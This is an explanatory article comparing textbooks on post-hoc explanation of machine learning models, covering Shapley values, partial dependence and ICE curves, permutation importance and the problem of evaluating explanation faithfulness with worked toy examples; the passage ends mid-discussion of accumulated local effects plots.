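# Textbooks on post-hoc explanation of machine learning models: what they teach and what they prepare students for

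## What is a post-hoc explanation?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's behaviour, produced after training and without changing the model. Machine learning models are programs that learn a rule from examples, and that rule is often far too large for anyone to read. Post-hoc methods try to extract something readable from the model, either by altering its inputs and observing the output or by analysing its internal parts mathematically. A small set of textbooks teaches these methods. The best known is Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, an open-access book for practitioners and students that reached its third edition in March 2025.

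The main reason to want an explanation is that a model can score well on test data while relying on a bad rule. Molnar's opening chapter, *Introduction*, collects cases of this. One image classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a whale detector relied on quirks of the audio files. Neither flaw lowered the test score. His chapter *Goals of Interpretability* describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients earlier and more aggressively, but it would have been a terrible guide to who needs treatment. The researchers caught the problem only because they had used a model that a person could read. Lenders also have a legal reason to want explanations. In the United States, a lender who refuses a loan must send the applicant the principal reasons, and *Navigating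 Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that companies have proposed explanation algorithms for writing these notices.

### One price, many questions

Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts apartment prices. The model predicts €300,000 for a 50-square-metre apartment on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The average prediction over all apartments is €310,000, and the difficulty is to explain why the model predicts €300,000 for this one.

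Someone who asks that could want to know any of these things:

- How much did each of the four facts push the prediction above or below the average? (There is a gap of −€10,000 to divide up.)
- What would the model predict if the owner allowed cats and nothing else changed?
- What is the smallest change that would bring the prediction to €320,000?
- Why is the prediction lower than the one for the apartment next door?
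- How does the model treat cat bans in general?
- Which apartments in the training data led the model to this price?
- What calculation runs between the four inputs and the price?
- Why do apartments with a cat ban sell for less?

Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Shapley values are one way of dividing up the gap. If the cat ban's Shapley value is −€50,000, an owner might lift the ban and expect the prediction to rise by €50,000. Molnar warns against this sort of reading: a positive Shapley value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, because the value is an average over many combinations of features and depends on which other apartments went into the comparison. Why such apartments sell for less is a question about the housing market, so even a perfect account of the model would answer it only if there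 were separate reasons to think the model mirrors the market.

Which question matters depends on who is asking. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) include the audience in their definition of explainability. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter from an earlier edition, Molnar draws on research in the humanities and social sciences and reports that people mostly ask why they got this outcome *instead of* another one, and that they like answers with one or two causes. For example, a homeowner wants to know why the estimate differs from the price she expected. An engineer looking for a bug, or a company with a legal duty to disclose, needs the full list of causes. Molnar also notes in the same chapter that people care less about whether an explanation is true to the model than about whether it is short and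 makes the right contrast.

### The parts of a model

A *feature* is one input variable, such as the floor area of an apartment, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence. A *prediction* is the model's output for one input, such as a price or the probability that a tumour is malignant. A *black-box model* is one whose computation is hidden or too complex for a person to follow. PHG Foundation's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes these two cases. If a company keeps a simple formula secret, publishing it would let people follow the computation, but publishing a complex model would not.

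A *neural network* is the standard example of a model that stays opaque even when all its parts are visible. It passes the input through many layers, each of which multiplies numbers by weights learned in training and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications. An *activation* is the value that a unit inside the network takes on a given input, so a new photograph produces new activations while the weights stay the same. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each input, that show how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. If the gradient for floor area were 2,000 at 50 square metres, adding a tenth of a square metre would add about €200 to the prediction. The slope may be a poor guide to the effect of adding 30 square metres, since it can change along the way.

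### How the books sort the methods

Molnar sorts the field in *Methods Overview* by three distinctions, and other textbooks use much the same ones.

An *interpretable by design* model is one that a person can read directly, because the training algorithm was only allowed to search among simple models. In a linear regression for apartment prices, the price is a sum:

$$\text{price} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{area} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{floor} + \dots$$

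Anyone can read $\beta_1$ as the number of euros the model adds per square metre. Even so, Molnar would call a model entirely interpretable only if it were something like a very short decision tree. When a model has hundreds of coefficients, a person can still read each one but can't keep them all in mind at once. *Post-hoc* methods start from the trained model, whatever kind it is.

A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, and a *global* one concerns the model's behaviour over a dataset. In *Interpretability*, a chapter of an earlier edition, Molnar used "explanation" only for single predictions, but the wider usage, which also covers global accounts, is common and more convenient.

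A *model-agnostic* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. According to Molnar, these methods take a sample of the data, alter it, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. For instance, to learn how much the apartment model relies on the floor number, one can shuffle the floor numbers among the apartments and measure how much worse the predictions become. This procedure doesn't depend on the type of model, so one can replace the model and keep the method. *Model-specific* methods need access to the model's internals, usually gradients or activations, and work only for models that have them.

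The table lists the main methods, including three from research on the internal workings of neural networks. All except those in the top row are post-hoc.

| Method | What it produces | Scope | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, short decision tree | A model that a person can read | Local and global | Interpretable by design |
| Partial dependence plot, accumulated local effects | A curve of the predictions against one feature | Global | Agnostic |
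| Permutation feature importance | A ranking of features by the error that shuffling causes | Global | Agnostic |
| Global surrogate model | A simple imitation of the whole model | Global | Agnostic |
| LIME | A simple imitation of the model around one input | Local | Agnostic |
| Shapley values, SHAP | A share of one prediction for each feature | Local, with global summaries | Agnostic |
| Saliency map, integrated gradients | A score for each pixel or word | Local | Specific: gradients |
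| Concept activation vector | A direction that stands for a human concept, such as "striped" | Global | Specific: activations and gradients |
| Influence function | The estimated effect of one training example | Usually local | Specific: gradients |
| Probe | A test for information in the activations | Global | Specific: activations |
| Activation patching | The change in output after a swap of activations | Local, or an average | Specific: activations |
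| Sparse autoencoder | A set of learned features | Global | Specific: activations |

Several of these methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. Such a score is called an *attribution*.

These categories overlap. Li writes in *Detecting Concepts*, a guest chapter in Molnar's book, that the concept method should work for any model that allows a directional derivative, so "specific" there means something closer to "differentiable". Molnar's own example blurs the line between interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation. In a linear regression, multiplying a feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the Shapley value, which is supposed to be post-hoc and model-agnostic. The categories still help readers find their way among the methods, but they can't be relied on to classify a method definitively.

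### Faithfulness and the missing answer key

Every post-hoc method in the table will produce an output for nearly any model it fits, whether or not that output is right about the model. Being right about the model is usually called *faithfulness*, which Shanklin and colleagues define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, since an explanation can persuade its readers and still miss the computation that led to the output. For example, a picture that highlighted the wolf's face as the decisive region for the wolf classifier would look sensible to almost everyone, but it would be false because the classifier relied on snow.

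Some methods can hardly go wrong in this way. If someone changes "cats banned" to "cats allowed" and reports the new predicted price, they are reporting a fact about the model. Attributions are riskier, and Molnar calls them a kind of model on top of the model. He therefore doubts that they are suitable for justification when the stakes are high.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict diabetes and applied four attribution methods to one patient's positive prediction. Body mass index counted against diabetes in the SHAP explanation and in favour of it in the one from integrated gradients. Both explanations could be right, because the methods define "contribution" differently, but a doctor couldn't tell that from the two charts.

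There is usually no correct answer to check an explanation against, as there is for an ordinary prediction. If somebody already knew how the network handled body mass index, nobody would need the explanation. Researchers have tried several substitutes for this missing *ground truth*, and each has a flaw.

One substitute is human judgement. People mark the part of an image that ought to matter, and the explanation scores well if it picks out the same part. This rewards plausibility, so the false explanation that highlights the wolf would get full marks.

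Another way to evaluate explanation methods is to test them on a model simple enough that the correct explanation is known. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) did this on three lending datasets by using each explanation as a rule for making predictions. If an explanation is faithful, every case that fits it should get a positive prediction from the true model. Explanations from LIME had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, while every other method in the comparison had zero. LIME produces weights rather than rules, so some of that error may come from converting the weights into rules. The larger limitation is that a method can do well on simple models but fail on the complicated ones people need it for. Rawal and colleagues also object that a linear model's coefficients, which are often used as the correct explanation, are the same for every input, so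 they cannot test whether a *local* explanation fits its own case.

The remaining tests alter the input. A researcher deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest, and if the prediction changes sharply, those features mattered. This at least measures the model's behaviour. But Rawal and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP also work by altering inputs, so the test may just favour methods that share its assumptions. They also object that altered inputs are often unlike anything in the real data. They prefer to measure how well the top-ranked features predict the model's outputs across real examples. However, a feature that the model ignores can still predict its output very well if it is correlated with a feature that the model uses.

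Tests that alter the input can also contradict each other. Two common ones apply to explanations that select a few words of a text. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's score when only the selected words remain, and a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when someone deletes the selected words, and here a large drop is good. Consider a toy model that scores film reviews. It starts from 0.4, adds 0.4 if the review contains "superb" or "excellent" or both, and adds 0.1 for "short". A review with all three words scores 0.9. Now compare two explanations, each consisting of one word:

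| Selected word | Score with only that word | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without that word | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "short" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

"Excellent" is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, but "short" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because "superb" replaces the contribution of "excellent" when that word is removed. The two measures disagree even though the model's whole formula fits in one sentence.

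Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three published tests: these two and a third that checks how well attributions predict changes in the output. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model, and that the setting, such as a loan refusal, can justify some of the choices. This seems right, so calling a method faithful tells readers very little unless the writer names the test.

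### From apartments to language models

These textbooks typically use examples about apartment prices, loans and photographs, but much of the current concern about AI is about transformer language models. A *transformer language model* is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position use information from earlier positions. To write a paragraph, the system repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

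*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its output. Researchers try to find out what the activations represent and which ones cause a given behaviour, often by changing some of them and observing the effect on the output. In Molnar's scheme, this would count as post-hoc and model-specific, like saliency maps, although the aim is closer to reverse engineering the network than to scoring the importance of inputs.

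Molnar writes in his *Introduction* that the basic concepts will help a reader understand and evaluate any new paper on interpretability. This is easy to believe for a paper about explaining credit scores. It is much less clear for a paper on the activations of a language model, where a single word is one feature among thousands and the interesting question is often what the network computed between input and output. What can a reader who has finished these books do, and with which models?

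## Which books teach these methods, and how do they differ?

Most books on post-hoc explanation teach partial dependence plots, permutation importance, LIME and SHAP, usually on tabular data. They differ in how much mathematics and code they contain, whether they cover neural networks, and how much they say about the ways each method fails. Molnar's book is the natural place to start, since several other writers in the field refer readers to it.

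### Molnar's open book

Molnar began the book in 2017 while working as a statistician in clinical research, and he wrote it on his free day. He recalls expecting plenty of resources on interpreting machine learning models but finding only scattered papers and blog posts, so he set out to write the guide he had been looking for. The side project grew into his PhD, as he writes in *Books*, and then into a career as a self-employed author. By March 2025, GitHub users had starred the repository for the book's source files 4,858 times, according to Ecosyste.ms' *interpretable-ml-book*.

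Molnar released the first full edition in February 2019 and the second in March 2022. The second added SHAP and a separate part on neural networks. The third came out on 13 March 2025, and he describes it as both a small and a big update. It has only two new chapters on methods. One covers ceteris paribus plots, which show how the prediction for a single case changes as one feature varies. The other covers leave-one-feature-out importance (LOFO), which retrains the model without a feature and measures how much the error grows. Retraining once per feature takes little compute for a model that sorts penguins into species but is infeasible for a large language model.

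The other additions, a chapter on the goals of interpretability and an overview of methods, are introductory. Molnar also deleted a chapter on two simple models, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, because he felt it raised more questions than it answered.

Earlier editions of Molnar's book used a cancer dataset for many examples, and the third uses penguin data instead. Molnar wanted data that was more accessible and less sensitive, but he had also coded the cancer outcome the wrong way round, which reversed the interpretations. The methods could not have revealed the error, because a chart in which a risk factor appears to protect patients looks as orderly as the correct one. Only someone who knows something about cancer would question it.

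The online version is free under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit Molnar and share the result on the same terms. He recommends the book to practitioners, students, teachers and researchers. Readers need basic knowledge of machine learning and basic university mathematics to follow the theory. In his *Introduction* he calls it more of a reference book that need not be read from cover to cover. He suggests that newcomers read the chapters on interpretability, its goals and the overview of methods, then look up the methods they need.

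The method chapters share a structure, which makes it easy to look things up. Each opens with a summary and a non-mathematical explanation, then gives the theory, an example on real data, a discussion of strengths and weaknesses, and a list of software. Molnar attributes the critical discussion to his training as a statistician. He also says he chose established methods over new ones because nobody could keep up with everything researchers publish.

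### Where the third edition stops

The table of contents of *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)* (Molnar, 2025) lists fifteen chapters on model-agnostic methods and five on neural networks. The neural network chapters cover learned features, saliency maps, concepts, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) and influential training examples. It lists no chapter on transformers, language models or mechanistic interpretability.

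The nearest thing is *Learned Features*, which in its second-edition text deals almost entirely with networks that classify images. It teaches two methods. *Feature visualization* starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels, with the network's weights held fixed, until the image makes one unit as active as possible. The result is often a strange picture in which a viewer may recognise dog snouts or buildings. *Network dissection* tests such impressions against labels. Researchers take about 60,000 images in which people have marked over 1,000 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, and compare the areas where a unit is most active with the areas that carry a given label:

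$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that is both active and labelled}}{\text{area that is active or labelled or both}}$$

The ratio is called intersection over union. In the original work, a unit counted as a detector of a concept if the ratio was above 0.04, a lenient threshold. If the active area and the labelled area are the same size, a unit can count as a dog detector when only about 8% of the area it responds to is dog. Even so, 193 of the 512 channels in one layer (sets of units that respond to the same pattern across the image) matched no concept. Molnar rightly warns of an "illusion of interpretability", because someone who has seen that one neuron responds to daisies still doesn't understand the network.

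The chapter's only passage on text is short and describes a 2015 study in which researchers trained a recurrent network, an older design for sequences, to predict the next character. They found a neuron that became active after an opening bracket and inactive at the closing one. Work on language models' internals often starts from this kind of observation, but the chapter gives no method for finding out how the rest of the network uses that neuron.

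Molnar's last chapter, *The Future of Interpretability*, is more surprising. One of its premises is that people can't specify a goal with all its constraints. He illustrates this with a genie who takes wishes literally and with *Paperclips*, a game in which the player is a machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that automation makes this problem worse and that interpretation methods can help close the gap between the goal people wrote down and the one they meant. Readers who know the AI safety literature will find this argument familiar.

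Molnar, though, expects model-agnostic methods to become more dominant, since they let people replace the model and keep the explanation method. This is a good argument for tabular data, where people replace models often, but a much weaker one for language models. A few companies train a few very expensive systems, most of them transformers, so a method that only works on transformers still covers most of what people want to explain. An earlier edition of *The Future of Interpretability* also predicted that interpretability could boost research on machine intelligence, but Molnar cut this from the third edition.

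Molnar has since moved on to tabular foundation models rather than language models. In January 2025, seven weeks before the new edition, he published a post titled "Why I almost stopped working on Interpretable Machine Learning" in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*. In September he ran a guest post by Tobias Pitters, who helps maintain the SHAP software, on six things Pitters hates about the software. By June 2026 Molnar was calling tabular foundation models his latest obsession, and he is now writing a book about them.

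According to the summary of *Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), developers pretrain these models on millions of mostly simulated datasets. For a new task, the user supplies the training data along with the cases to predict, and the model picks up the pattern without changing its weights, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Because the training examples are part of the input, a user can test how much one of them mattered to a prediction by leaving it out and running the model again. With an ordinary model, this test would require retraining.

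### The other open texts

*Explanatory Model Analysis*, by the statisticians Przemysław Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski, is the book most similar to Molnar's and is also free online. It divides the methods into those for one instance and those for a whole dataset, which is the same as the distinction between local and global methods. The main practical difference is that Molnar ends a chapter with a list of software, while Biecek and Burzykowski print working code in R and Python, the two languages most data analysts use. Their code uses the DALEX package.

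Biecek and Burzykowski's chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* shows how they handle a method's limits. It explains a model's prediction of whether Johnny D, an eight-year-old boy in first class, would survive the sinking of the Titanic. A feature's contribution depends on which other features come before it in the calculation, so they compute it for 25 random orderings and average the results to estimate the Shapley value. They also plot the spread of the contributions behind each average. Johnny's age raises his predicted chance of survival in every ordering, but his fare and class raise it in some orderings and lower it in others because the model uses the two together. They tell readers to treat the values for fare and class with caution. Someone who saw only the averages, 0.0140 for fare and 0.0246 for class, would take them for small, steady effects.

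The book leaves out methods that need a network's internals, so a student who wants saliency maps or concepts has to go elsewhere.

Dandl, Biecek and colleagues cover similar ground in *Model Interpretation*, a single chapter of the manual for mlr3, a family of R packages for machine learning. They keep the theory brief, recommend Molnar for the rest, and devote most of the chapter to commands and advice on using them. For example, they tell readers to compute permutation importance on data that the model hasn't seen, and to repeat the shuffling more than the default five times to get useful error bars. They also recommend drawing the curves for individual cases alongside a partial dependence plot, because the average can hide differences in how a feature affects people.

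Dandl and colleagues are too generous in one of their own checks. They fit a small decision tree to imitate a model that rates credit applicants in Germany as good or bad risks, and they rightly insist on measuring how well the tree does this before anyone interprets it. The tree agrees with the model on about 82% of 330 applicants, which they call good enough for further interpretation. However, by their own figures, the model rates 265 of the 330 as good risks, so a surrogate that always predicted "good" would agree with it on about 80%. The tree identifies only 26 of the 65 applicants whom the model rates as bad risks. Because it misses most of them, it is a poor guide to why the model turns people down.

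The third open text is a lecture course from LMU Munich, whose slides give a practical reason why this literature favours model-agnostic methods. Analysts usually try many types of model and don't know in advance which will do best, so explanations that work with any of them are useful. The slides add that model-specific methods have the advantage of exploiting the model's structure.

These texts are not fully independent of one another. Biecek co-wrote both *Explanatory Model Analysis* and the mlr3 chapter. Giuseppe Casalicchio, another of the chapter's authors, built one of its three R packages with Molnar, and Susanne Dandl, its first author, contributed to Molnar's chapter on counterfactual explanations. Their shared focus on model-agnostic methods for tabular data is best read as the outlook of one fairly small circle. That outlook is sensible for tabular data, but it doesn't establish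 what matters most in interpretability generally.

### The publishers' handbooks

Technical publishers sell books on the same methods to people who need to explain a model at work. The second edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* (Masís, 2023) has 606 pages, while the PDF of Molnar's third edition has 364. Masís wrote the first edition mainly for data scientists, developers and data stewards who are under pressure to explain how their AI systems work, and he expects readers to know Python well.

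Masís builds his book around cases. The publisher's summary lists flight delay prediction, waste sorting, and COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The cases teach readers how to choose a method for a messy practical problem, which a chapter on a single method can't do. Masís also goes further than Molnar into what to do once an explanation has exposed a flaw. The first edition already taught readers to reduce bias in datasets and to impose *monotonic constraints*, which force a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature grows. Suppose a partial dependence plot shows the apartment model lowering its predicted price between 90 and 100 square metres because the data contains few apartments of that size. Molnar's book would help a reader find the dip, and Masís's would help them prevent it by retraining the model with a monotonic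 constraint.

This format can reduce assumptions to an aside. In one example, Masís ranks the risk factors for cardiovascular disease with a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability. Just before he starts, he remarks that if this were the reader's real job and lives depended on it, they should read the latest research and consult experts. This is good advice, but it leaves the hardest part to the reader. The model's coefficients rank the *causes* of a disease only if the analyst has accounted for everything that varies with them, and an expert can help with that only if the analyst knows to ask. Masís does disclaim any attempt to cover the whole field, and in his last chapter he describes the book as a starting point for beginners that can also add to what more advanced readers know.

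Handbooks also cover failure. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, a chapter in O'Reilly's handbook *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, covers the major pitfalls of post-hoc explanation and recommends combining it with models that people can read directly. It closes with the British "A-level scandal", in which an explainable and thoroughly documented model still made decisions for which nobody was accountable. This is a harsher lesson than most academic texts offer, because the model had met every technical demand for transparency. Given the credit example in the mlr3 chapter as well, the type of publisher, university or commercial, is a poor guide to how carefully a book treats the limits of a method. A better test is whether its chapter on a method includes a worked example of that method going wrong.

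Ajay Thampi's *Interpretable AI* (Manning) covers neural networks in more depth than most textbooks on explanation. Thampi is a machine learning engineer who works on responsible AI and fairness. After three chapters on partial dependence, LIME, SHAP, anchors (rules that keep a prediction the same whatever the values of the other features) and saliency maps, he spends a full chapter, *Understanding layers and units*, on network dissection. Readers apply it to an image classifier and then study the method's strengths and weaknesses. Molnar covers the same method in half a chapter, so Thampi's book is the better choice for readers who want hands-on practice examining a network's internals.

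Two more handbooks have narrower uses. Michael Munn and David Pitman's *Explainable AI for Practitioners* (O'Reilly) has separate chapters for tabular data, images and text, which suits readers who know what data they have but not which method fits it. Aditya Bhattacharya's *Applied Machine Learning Explainability Techniques* (Packt) concentrates on LIME, SHAP and concept activation vectors. Its reading list on concepts is useful in itself, and includes Molnar's chapter *Detecting Concepts* and Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's paper on linear classifier probes, one of the main tools for studying what a language model's activations contain. Molnar has also written a book on SHAP alone.

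### Coverage of language models

These books have so far given language models little coverage. Among the general books on explanation, only the second edition of Masís has a chapter on transformers. Mechanistic interpretability appears instead in Packt's *LLM Design Patterns*, a handbook on building with language models. Its section *Mechanistic interpretability* presents the subject as a step beyond "surface-level explanations" to the way neurons, layers and attention heads process information. A section in a general engineering handbook can introduce the subject but hardly amounts to a course.

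The table compares the five texts that try to cover a range of methods. "No" means a text has no chapter or main section on the subject.

| Method family | Molnar, third edition | Biecek and Burzykowski | Dandl and colleagues | Masís, second edition | Thampi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and other feature effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME or other surrogate models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
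| Shapley values and SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactuals or anchors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients and saliency maps | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Units or concepts inside a network | Yes | No | No | Activations of image networks | Yes |
| Influence of training examples | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Transformers | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No | No | No | No | No |

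Molnar's book has the widest range and is the only one of the five with a chapter on the influence of training examples. For a student who wants to work on language models, the most useful combination is probably Molnar for the ideas and their weaknesses, Thampi's chapter for practice with a network's units, and Masís for a first look at a transformer. None of the three explains how to trace a computation through a transformer.

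## How do the books teach partial dependence and feature importance?

All five of the texts compared above teach the *partial dependence plot*, a curve of a model's average prediction against one feature. Molnar gives the recipe in his chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*. To see how the apartment model treats floor area, an analyst sets the area of every apartment in the data to 30 square metres, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions. This gives one point on the curve. The analyst then does the same for 40 square metres, 50 and so on, and joins the points:

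$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v,\, x_C^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $v$ is the value the analyst gives to the chosen feature, $n$ is the number of cases, and $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for all the other features of case $i$, which keep their actual values.

Molnar draws partial dependence curves for a model that predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. Predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20°C, level off, and drop slightly around 30°C. The curve for wind speed stays level between 25 and 35 km/h, where he would expect fewer people to cycle. He points out that the data contains few such windy days, so the model probably couldn't learn anything useful about them. Marks along the axis show where the data lies, which makes this scarcity easy to spot. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) recommends a histogram of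 the feature for the same reason.

### When the average hides the effect

Suppose a model with two features computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2$, and $x_2$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever the value of $x_1$.

| Value given to $x_1$ | Prediction when $x_2 = +1$ | Prediction when $x_2 = -1$ | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

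The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat at zero, even though raising $x_1$ by one changes every prediction by one. Half of the predictions go up and half go down, so the average doesn't change.

The usual remedy is to plot the curves before averaging them. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve shows the prediction for one case as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. In this example the ICE curves are straight lines with slopes of +1 and −1, and the partial dependence curve is their average. Two features *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as it does here.

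A trained model can behave in the same way, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, showed with simulated data. They drew three independent features between −1 and 1 and generated the outcome, apart from some noise, as

$$Y = 3X_1 - 6X_2 + 12X_2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0)$$

The last term applies only when $X_3$ is at least zero, so the slope for $X_2$ is +6 in about half the cases and −6 in the rest. They then used 1,000 cases to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was almost flat, while some ICE curves rose and others fell.

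Molnar gives this warning clearly. He adds that ICE curves don't show which other feature determines the direction, and suggests drawing a separate partial dependence curve for each subgroup. In the toy example, splitting the cases by $x_2$ gives the two sloping lines. In Dandl and colleagues' credit model, by contrast, the ICE curves for the loan amount are roughly parallel, so the average represents most applicants fairly well. In *Explanatory Model Analysis*, Biecek and Burzykowski likewise plot the spread behind each average Shapley value.

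Teaching material can lose this point when condensing it. In *Black-box Model Interpretation*, New York University lecture slides that use Molnar's bicycle data, Silva (2025) tells students that a flat line means the feature is "globally unimportant". A later slide lists hidden differences between cases as a drawback, but a student who learned the first rule would discard $x_1$. In *Dataset sources*, a section of the second edition of his Packt handbook, Masís describes interactions as what a model may do with correlated features. But correlation is a property of the data, and an interaction is a property of the function the model computes. The toy example contradicts his description too, since its features are independent and its formula consists only of an interaction.

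### Shuffling a feature

Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later extended it to any model. As Molnar explains in his chapter *Permutation Feature Importance*, the analyst measures the model's error on test data before and after shuffling one feature's values, and reports the difference or the ratio. When Molnar shuffled body mass in a model that predicts penguins' sex, the error grew by a factor of 15.4. In Dandl and colleagues' credit model, shuffling the most important feature, the state of the applicant's bank account, increased the error by a factor of only about 1.18.

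This method detects the effect that partial dependence missed. Suppose the true outcome is exactly $x_1 \cdot x_2$, so the toy model makes no errors, and $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2/3. Shuffling $x_2$ also raises it to 2/3, and so does shuffling both. The two importances therefore add up to twice the increase from shuffling both features. Molnar explains that shuffling either feature destroys the interaction, so the method counts it once for each.

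An importance score doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, such as whether heavier penguins are more or less likely to be female. Permutation importance also depends on the model's errors, which matters when a model has learned noise. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 random features and an outcome unrelated to any of them. On test data, every feature had a permutation importance of about zero because none of them improved the predictions, but SHAP values showed that the model was using them. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a low permutation importance that a lending model ignores an applicant's age.

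Masís introduces the method in his first edition by saying that shuffling a feature with no strong relationship to the outcome won't increase the error by much, if at all. This rule holds for the 20 random features, but it can fail when features are correlated.

### Combinations that never occur

Partial dependence and permutation importance both give cases feature values they never had. If the features are correlated, some of the resulting cases are absurd. In *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, Molnar gives the example of setting every home's living area to 30 square metres, even for homes with ten rooms. *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a chapter from a student book at LMU Munich, shuffles the weekdays in the bicycle data and gets a Wednesday that counts as a non-working day. Predicting for such cases is called *extrapolation*, and the predictions can be strange because training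 never penalised the model for getting them wrong.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measured the damage on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, the sixth 0, and the last four 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In one version all the features were independent, and in the other the first two had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 cases, repeated the simulation 50 times, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

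All three models ranked the features correctly when the features were independent. With correlated features, the random forests and neural networks ranked the first two features above others of equal weight, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked everything correctly, because a linear model fitted to data from a linear process also extrapolates correctly. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch note is very common. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

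A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$, so the training cases lay along a diagonal with two empty corners. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many cases into those corners. A decision tree predicts by averaging nearby training cases, and for a point in an empty corner the nearest ones lie at one end of the diagonal or the other. Shuffling can therefore change the prediction a lot, which makes $x_2$ look important even though it has no effect on the outcome. The neural networks went wrong in a different way, with predictions in the empty corners that varied widely from one trained network to the next.

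Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives that stay close to the data. One can replace a feature's values with values that are plausible given the case's other features, which gives a *conditional* importance, or remove or shuffle the feature and train a new model. The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), takes the same general approach. In the ten-feature simulation, these alternatives agreed, but they lowered the importance of the two correlated features. Hooker and Mentch show that, for linear models, importance under these methods is proportional to the part of a feature's variance that the other features can't predict. With a correlation of 0.9, that part is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so each of the two features keeps about a fifth of the importance it would have if it were independent.

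Shuffling can thus overrate a pair of correlated features, while the alternatives can make both look dispensable because each can substitute for the other. Molnar and colleagues say the choice depends on what the analyst wants to know, since ordinary shuffling is true to the model but not to the data, and the conditional versions are the reverse. (The same choice comes up for Shapley values.) Retraining measures a different model altogether. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance and quite low after retraining. The low rank is useful to someone deciding whether to collect temperature data, but it would mislead someone checking what the existing model does with temperature.

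Correlation can also lower a feature's ordinary permutation importance. In one of Molnar's examples, a random forest predicts rain, and its most important feature is the temperature at 8 a.m. on the day before. He then adds the temperature at 9 a.m. Some trees now use one temperature and some use the other, so both end up in the middle of the ranking. Someone who can check only the top three features for measurement errors would no longer check either temperature.

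In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed. They propose three replacements and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One is a conditional form of the measure that Rudin, a co-author of the paper, had helped to introduce.

### Local differences

*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) plots correct the partial dependence curve for correlated features. Averaging the predictions for homes that actually have about 30 square metres, then for homes with about 40, and so on, is not enough. Larger homes have more rooms, so this curve would rise even if the model ignored area and used only the number of rooms.

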